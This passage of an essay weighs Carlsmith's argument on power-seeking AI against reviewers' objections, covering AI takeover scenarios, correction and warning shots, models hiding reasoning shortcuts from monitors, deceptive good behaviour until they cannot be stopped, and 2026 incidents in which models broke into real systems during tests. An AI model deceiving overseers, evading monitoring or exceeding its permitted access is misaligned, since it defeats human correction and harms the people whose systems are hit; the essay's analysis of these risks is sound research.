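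- **Control of computing.** AI runs on chips, so a navy could stop shipments of them and missiles could destroy a rogue system's data centres. "Why would we let it?" he asked of an AI that tried to get most of the world's computing power. Carlsmith answered that running a trained system takes much less computing power than training it, so a dangerous AI might not need a large share. It could also buy or hide what it used, or work under the protection of a company or government.
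- **Correlated failure.** Aschenbrenner doubted that many different AIs would all go wrong in the same way and cooperate for years to conceal it. Carlsmith didn't think they had to cooperate. If nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He expected many of these systems to deceive people, but each for its own reasons.

The point about computing is strong against a single rogue system in a known location, but much weaker if the misaligned AIs share data centres with the systems that run hospitals and banks. Destroying those data centres would do enormous damage to whoever gave the order.

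Carlsmith did not share Aschenbrenner's assumption that people would reverse any seizure of power short of a complete takeover. He thought an AI that copied itself across the internet and quietly made money might become one more problem the world lives with. But he found some comfort in a world of many AIs, because he expected humans and moderately powerful misaligned systems to bargain with each other in complicated ways, and did not expect the AIs to unite against humanity.

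### Can aligned AI make up the difference?

Both sides agree that people need some way to stay competitive. The best way would be to build aligned APS systems about as capable as the misaligned ones. Carlsmith thinks this would help a lot if the alignment tax, the extra resources needed to build an aligned system instead of a riskier one, is low enough. Otherwise people would have to rely on advantages such as specialised AI, good security, control of chips and existing armies. Carlsmith calls these a "temporary fix, if it works at all", since the misaligned systems keep improving.

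Aschenbrenner expected more from them, partly because he thought less dangerous AIs could help researchers solve alignment in the meantime. Carlsmith agreed that this was one of the main ways things could go well. A temporary advantage might be enough if people use the time to solve alignment.

The philosopher Ben Levinstein, another reviewer, wanted Carlsmith to say more about the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs. This is reasonable, because nearly all the leading systems are misaligned in Carlsmith's "tenuous" case, and a mixture seems at least as likely.

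In a world with both aligned and misaligned AIs, a lot depends on whether the alignment tax is a one-time loss of resources or permanently slows growth. If it permanently slows growth, even a very large head start can be temporary. As an invented example, suppose aligned AIs start with ten times the resources of misaligned ones and double them every 12 months. If the misaligned AIs also double theirs every 12 months, the aligned AIs stay ten times ahead. If the misaligned AIs double theirs every 10 months instead, they catch up in a little under 17 years. If they double theirs every 6 months, they catch up in about 40 months.

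Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that an aligned AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones, and that systems which don't prioritise gaining power will probably lose influence to those that do. However, customers don't want AI that ignores instructions, so developers have commercial reasons to pay for at least some alignment. The danger is that they pay for good behaviour only in ordinary use, and not in the rare situations where an AI could seize power.

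Each argument therefore leaves out a step. Aschenbrenner gives good reasons to think that AIs would restrain each other, but does not show that humans would keep their power as a result. Carlsmith explains how humans could lose out to many competing AIs, but does not show that nearly all the best systems would be misaligned, or that aligned ones would be too expensive to keep up. He also assumes that AIs with planning and strategic awareness would be better at gaining power than narrower tools. He finds this highly plausible but not guaranteed, and says it would be a big comfort if it were false.

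Carlsmith still thinks a single winner is possible. He told Aschenbrenner that the advantages from advanced AI might be so large and grow so fast that actors with "realistic leads", including misaligned AIs, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He accepted that anyone who believes this has to explain why no state or company has already taken over the world, and suggested that future technology will be more powerful and will change faster. But he didn't say how long a realistic lead is, and Kokotajlo's later correction is a problem for his argument, because faster progress can shorten existing leads. By 2024 Aschenbrenner himself thought that a lead of two or three years could be decisive. If so, rivals can restrain a misaligned AI only while they stay close behind it.

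### What humans would lose

AI could become very powerful without making humans less powerful. Adam Bales (2025), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates "power-to", the ability to do things, from "power-over", the ability to make others do things. Someone who cures cancer and gets rich gains power-to, and so do the patients. The usual argument that AIs will seek power is about power-to, so it does not follow directly that humans will lose power.

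Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. In "domination", AIs have illegitimate power over people. "Incapacitation" means people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. "Disenfranchisement" means humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops. Carlsmith's chimpanzee comparison is mostly about disenfranchisement, which people could suffer while living quite comfortably.

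Bales argues that if AIs become powerful and don't care about human flourishing, they would have a reason to rule people only within a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A weak AI couldn't rule people, and a very strong one would gain little from it because it would not need human labor or fear human resistance. AI might pass through this zone as it improves, or the zone might not exist, because any system able to rule us might already be too strong to gain much by doing so.

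Even inside the zone, trade might serve an AI better than force. If attacked, people would retaliate with whatever AI they still controlled, and in a multipolar world they could ally with some AIs against others. That supports Aschenbrenner. However, Bales also cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make it more likely because each country depends less on any one of the others. If the same is true of AIs, trade would protect humans best when there is only one advanced AI to trade with.

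An AI with no interest in ruling people could still take resources they need. This seems closer to what happened to chimpanzees, who lost much of their habitat to people who wanted the land and had no particular wish to control chimpanzees. Bales thinks the risk is greater if AIs have long-term, large-scale goals, because AIs with such goals can always use more resources. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting AI to become that powerful is still speculative.

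### Would disempowerment be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith was 95% confident that disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. By this he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Human extinction would normally count, but so could a world where people survive and AIs with worthless goals decide everything else.

Carlsmith doesn't share the optimistic view that all sufficiently intelligent beings will discover the same moral truths. If you program an AI to lose at chess, he says, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI might recognise moral truths and still not act on them. Carlsmith takes more seriously the idea that intelligent agents would learn to cooperate for practical reasons, but he thinks it unwise to rely on this when the AIs are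 much stronger than we are.

He doesn't claim that humans have a right to rule forever. Some AIs might be conscious and have just claims to political rights, and sharing power with them might be right. He wants people to understand that choice and make it deliberately, rather than have AIs they no longer control force it on them.

Aschenbrenner was much less worried. He thought people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals, so any AI that took over would probably be only slightly misaligned. It might, for instance, maximise GDP and neglect opera. He compared this to a victory for a political party you don't like. He also thought AI might develop values as good as ours or better, since evolution, a crude process, had produced creatures with a sophisticated morality.

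The first reason depends on the earlier dispute. If people can easily stop a dangerous AI, the ones they fail to stop will mostly be harmless. Carlsmith believes they can't, so the AIs that remain could be dangerous too. He also doubted that a world run to maximise GDP would be pleasant, because GDP and human welfare go together only under present conditions, and might not if an AI pushed GDP to extremes. On the second reason, he asked whether training a system to maximise clicks would give it something like human morality.

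These disagreements explain much of the gap between their numbers. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for the second, third and fourth premises, but put the chance of disempowerment at 20% instead of 40%, and the chance that it would be a catastrophe at 50% instead of 95%. His total was about 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's. The largest difference, however, was that he gave APS systems only a 25% chance of being possible by 2070, which now looks too low. If both men treated that premise as certain and changed nothing else, Aschenbrenner's total would be about 2% and Carlsmith's about 8%.

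## Would the world notice and correct course in time?

Carlsmith gave the world a 60% chance of avoiding disempowerment even after misaligned AI had done a trillion dollars of damage. His estimate depends on what he calls correction, which means that people notice an AI is seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. Correction can be easy, for example if a developer sees that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. But it could be very difficult if the AI has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

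### Why early failures might be enough

The first AIs to seek power will probably be bad at it. Carlsmith points out that weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when someone will stop them. He uses the term "warning shot" for cases where people catch and correct such a system. The system might have lied to its operators, broken out of a closed test environment or taken resources without permission. Researchers could also provoke this behaviour in a controlled setting. Carlsmith would rather have these warnings early, when people have more time to learn from them.

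Garfinkel was more optimistic about such warnings in his 2020 interview. If progress is gradual and misalignment is a real problem, he said, people should notice it "well before the point where it's catastrophic". He hoped they would then stop building systems that kept failing in the same way and have plenty of time to work on solutions.

A serious failure might also lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws, sign treaties or even ban some kinds of automation worldwide. Carlsmith notes that people have held back from powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power, plausibly by more than was good for them. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

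These precedents are encouraging, but a country that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, whereas a company that gives up its best AI has no equally good substitute and must compete with companies that keep theirs.

### Why they might not be enough

People can notice a problem and fix only the part they can see. Carlsmith warns that an AI penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Google described something similar in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). After a training run accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model discussed 61% fewer of them, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

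More capable systems would also show fewer warning signs, whether or not they were better aligned, because they could better predict which misbehavior people would catch. Developers might conclude that they had solved the problem, or that the earlier systems had misbehaved only because they were stupid. An AI might behave well for years after its release and seek power only once other AIs had thrown society into disorder.

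Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the clumsy stage might hardly exist. Understanding why money or computing power would be useful may take much the same ability as understanding that people will object if you steal them. If so, an AI could learn to hide its attempts soon after it first had a reason to make them. This is a good answer to Garfinkel, since capabilities could improve gradually without a gradual increase in visible misbehaviour.

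Even a clear warning might not stop everyone. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s, yet emissions continued. One anonymous reviewer of Carlsmith's report thought the comparison between climate change and AI was misleading, because far more people can emit carbon than can build advanced AI. Carlsmith notes that damage from AI could be much more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it.

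In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), Garfinkel said he could not imagine an American company releasing a product that it thought had a 50% chance of killing everyone, just to beat another American company. He could much more easily imagine one dismissing a speculative 0.25% risk of disaster. Rival states worried him more, because no higher authority can hold them to an agreement and the loser may face military force.

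But small risks add up, even if no developer is a maniac. If developers took 100 independent risks of 0.25% each, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 22%.

All of this gets worse if capabilities rise very quickly, because people have less experience of failures to learn from and less time to act on what they learn. Some decisions can still be fast. For example, Garfinkel suggested to Carlsmith that a company can recall a product quickly. Treaties and alignment research usually take much longer.

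### How would it actually happen?

Garfinkel reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021 and put the chance of disempowerment at 30%, given the earlier premises. He found the discussion of correction "reasonably persuasive", but had trouble picturing the permanent disempowerment of humanity unless something dramatic happened, such as everyone being killed. He thought people's ability to change course probably depended on whether they lost influence gradually, to different sets of AIs from year to year, or in a single disaster.

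Carlsmith replied that he wanted to be clearer about this himself. He thought piecemeal disempowerment was possible, but was more optimistic that people would notice a slow version and coordinate to stop it. He put the most weight on two other scenarios. In one, some subset of AIs gets nearly all the power through something like a decisive strategic advantage. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power within a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years, without coordinating a rebellion.

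In this reply, Carlsmith's argument seems to depend more on speed than it does in his report. The second scenario could happen without a single winner, but both scenarios leave people little time to respond. Anyone who expects the shift to take 30 years should therefore put the chance of disempowerment lower than Carlsmith did, unless they think people would fail to act even with decades of warning.

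Garfinkel's larger doubt was about how anyone would train such an AI by accident. He saw a very large "gap" between the behaviour of a harmless personal assistant and successful world conquest. That gap includes incompetent attempts at conquest, smaller acts of violence, and skills an assistant would never need. If an AI learns from human feedback, people would have to keep rewarding worse and worse behaviour for it to get from one to the other. Garfinkel thought it was an open question whether AI is more like planes, which are naturally prone to a dangerous failure such as crashing, or like trousers, which no sensible way of making them would cause to explode.

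Carlsmith was mostly worried about AIs that behave well from bad motives. Suppose developers train an AI to do science, and it comes to want to learn as much as possible, whatever the consequences. If it realises that people would stop it from acting on this, it may behave well until they can't. Its trainers would reward the good behaviour without changing the goal, and nobody would see any failed attempts to take power beforehand. Carlsmith admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story". He said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

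Garfinkel had already conceded that an AI that plans could work through the intermediate steps in its own internal simulations, where people might not notice them. The gap is therefore a strong objection if an AI has to learn conquest by practising it, but a weaker one if it can plan in private.

### Garfinkel's later views

By May 2023 Garfinkel put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage. His answers in 2021 had implied 0.4%, but that figure covered only one specific argument and only the period up to 2070, so the two numbers don't show how far he had changed his mind.

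He still thought gradual progress would help, because the longer training and selection go on, the more chances people have to notice that they are giving the wrong feedback. He also told Hear This Idea that people underrated the possibility of a period when AIs are deceptive but can't yet do anything terrible. Some might misbehave and do limited damage. People could ask an older, more reliable AI how to deal with them, and might learn to build trustworthy systems before the period ended.

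Garfinkel also doubted that training was likely to produce deception. Human evolution sometimes rewarded killing, yet most people have a strong aversion to it, even when it would be useful and nobody would find out. AI developers could penalise violence far more consistently than evolution did. This is reassuring about obvious violence, though Garfinkel conceded that people still kill. The argument applies less to quieter ways of gaining power, such as collecting money and permissions, because developers will often want their AIs to do these things.

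He expected the arguments for catastrophe to look weaker on closer examination, but thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that they would turn out to be very strong. Even so, he thought people who care about the long-term effects of AI should probably work on this risk before any other, because more safety research and slower releases might prevent it.

### The pessimists

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argued that few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. A million hours of work by six-year-olds, he suggested, might be useless for a task that fourteen-year-olds could accomplish in the same number of hours. If AI crossed that kind of threshold in a weekend, the world would have no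 large but survivable disaster to learn from.

Soares also expected people to fail to act on any warning they did get. He called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Only a handful of academics defended that research, whereas enormous businesses would defend AI.

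Carlsmith found this "fairly compelling", but answered that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked strong reactions. He imagined a rogue AI crashing the financial system and killing 50 million people before governments stopped it by turning off the internet. He could then imagine countries threatening to bomb each other's large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough to change minds, but thought AI was unlikely to cause a disaster within such a narrow range. Carlsmith said he was considering revising his estimate, because a trillion dollars of damage might be more closely linked to full disempowerment than he had assumed.

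Together, Soares's and Carlsmith's examples show that the size of a disaster is a poor guide to the response. The pandemic did far more harm than Three Mile Island. It is hard to predict whether an AI disaster would produce a crackdown, although a single dramatic event with an obvious culprit seems more likely to do so than many scattered losses.

Kokotajlo also reviewed the report. He thought a lot of optimism about AI depended on warning shots, and that suitable ones could fail to occur for many reasons. He expected civilisation to respond badly even if they occurred, and put the chance of disempowerment at 95%.

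The forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith's framing leads readers to ask whether a particular set of AIs will disempower humanity. Lifland thought they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody will ever release an AI that would do so. Until then, correction has to work every time. For example, if it had a hypothetical 5% chance of failing each year, it would have a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 years. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state was important, but thought estimating the chance of a good future overall would bring in too many other problems, including the misuse of aligned AI.

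The yearly risk should fall if each failure leads to better laws and safer systems, and rise if AIs get better at hiding.

### How much the disagreement matters

Eleven reviewers gave a probability for disempowerment, assuming the earlier premises were true. Besides those already mentioned, they included the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Wallace and the AI researcher Neel Nanda. The third column of the table multiplies each reviewer's figure by that reviewer's probability that trillion-dollar failures happen. The last column puts the reviewer's disempowerment figure into Carlsmith's calculation and leaves his other five numbers unchanged.

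| Reviewer | Disempowerment, given trillion-dollar failures | Such failures and then disempowerment | Carlsmith's total with the reviewer's disempowerment figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 86% | 12.2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 9% | 11.6% |
| Lifland | 80% | 72% | 10.3% |
| Wallace | 75% | 71% | 9.6% |
| Nanda | 64% | 40% | 8.2% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 20% | 6.4% |
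| Carlsmith (for comparison) | 40% | 26% | 5.1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 3.9% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 13% | 2.6% |
| Anonymous 2 | far below 1% | far below 1% | far below 0.13% |
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.06% |

Soares is missing because he mainly answered a shorter version of the argument, but he also gave an off-the-cuff 95% for this premise.

Seven of the eleven reviewers were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about disempowerment, but that count overstates their pessimism about correction. The first anonymous reviewer gave trillion-dollar failures only a 10% chance, because they expected warning shots and the response to them to prevent such failures. If the failures happened anyway, correction had presumably already failed, and the reviewer thought disempowerment 90% likely. Carlsmith also counted warning shots as a reason why failures on that scale might never happen. The third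 column is therefore a better measure of confidence in correction, and only five of the eleven are above him there. Garfinkel found the two premises hard to judge separately and would have preferred to estimate disempowerment directly.

Garfinkel's 30% does little to explain why his total was so much lower than Carlsmith's. Substituting it into Carlsmith's estimate lowers the total only from 5.1% to 3.9%. Garfinkel reached 0.4% mainly because he put the chance that alignment is difficult at 15% instead of 40%, and the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 30% instead of 65%. His estimate for APS systems now looks far too low. Raising it to 100% and changing nothing else would bring his total to about 1.4%.

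A later group was much more optimistic about correction. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) reported that the forecasting company Good Judgment had asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to review his report and forecast its premises. They also answered three questions about when artificial general intelligence would arrive and one about the risk of catastrophe if it got out of control.

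Their median estimate was 25% for trillion-dollar failures, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, and 5% for disempowerment, compared with his 40%. They put the chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe at 40%, and the chance that the whole argument was true at 1%. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment with their 5% would reduce his total to about 0.6%. On the separate question of existential catastrophe by 2200 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, they gave 6%. Carlsmith did not move his own estimates far towards theirs.

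Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting whether humanity will lose control of its future. They also gave artificial general intelligence only a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, which looks much too low now. They may still be right about correction, which depends more on politics and institutions than on the pace of research, but that low forecast is a reason not to treat their 5% estimate as conclusive.

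### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the world got some warnings. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), its Claude models broke into real outside systems four times during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

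Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they did in these four cases. British government testers reported a separate incident. Meta's and Google's models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

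These incidents were warning shots only in a loose sense. The models gained access that nobody had meant them to have, but they were trying to finish a task and showed no sign of seeking power for later use. The incidents support Garfinkel's expectation that problems would become visible before they became catastrophic, but they provide little evidence about whether people would catch an AI that was trying to hide, which is the case that worries Carlsmith most.

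Some governments have already begun to prepare for a loss of control over AI. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) cite California's Senate Bill 53, the European Union's code of practice and a proposed US law, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, as frameworks that already address it. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology proposed monitoring the danger with the methods intelligence agencies use to watch for signs of an attack.

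But someone has to act on the signs. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a commentator with a background in counterterrorism argued that too often signs of danger are visible but no one puts them together into a picture compelling enough to prompt action.

After the companies disclosed the incidents, the US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law.

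Coordination between companies also faced a legal challenge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). On November 9, two months after its last disclosure, Anthropic released a more capable model.

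It seems too early to call this a squandered warning, as Soares probably would. The incidents did far less damage than the disasters he and Carlsmith had argued about, and a few months is not long for a legislature. But at the pace METR measured in November, the length of task a model can complete more than doubles in four months.

The rules under discussion might also work better for visible failures than for hidden ones. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). That would be hard to show for an AI that behaved well in every test.
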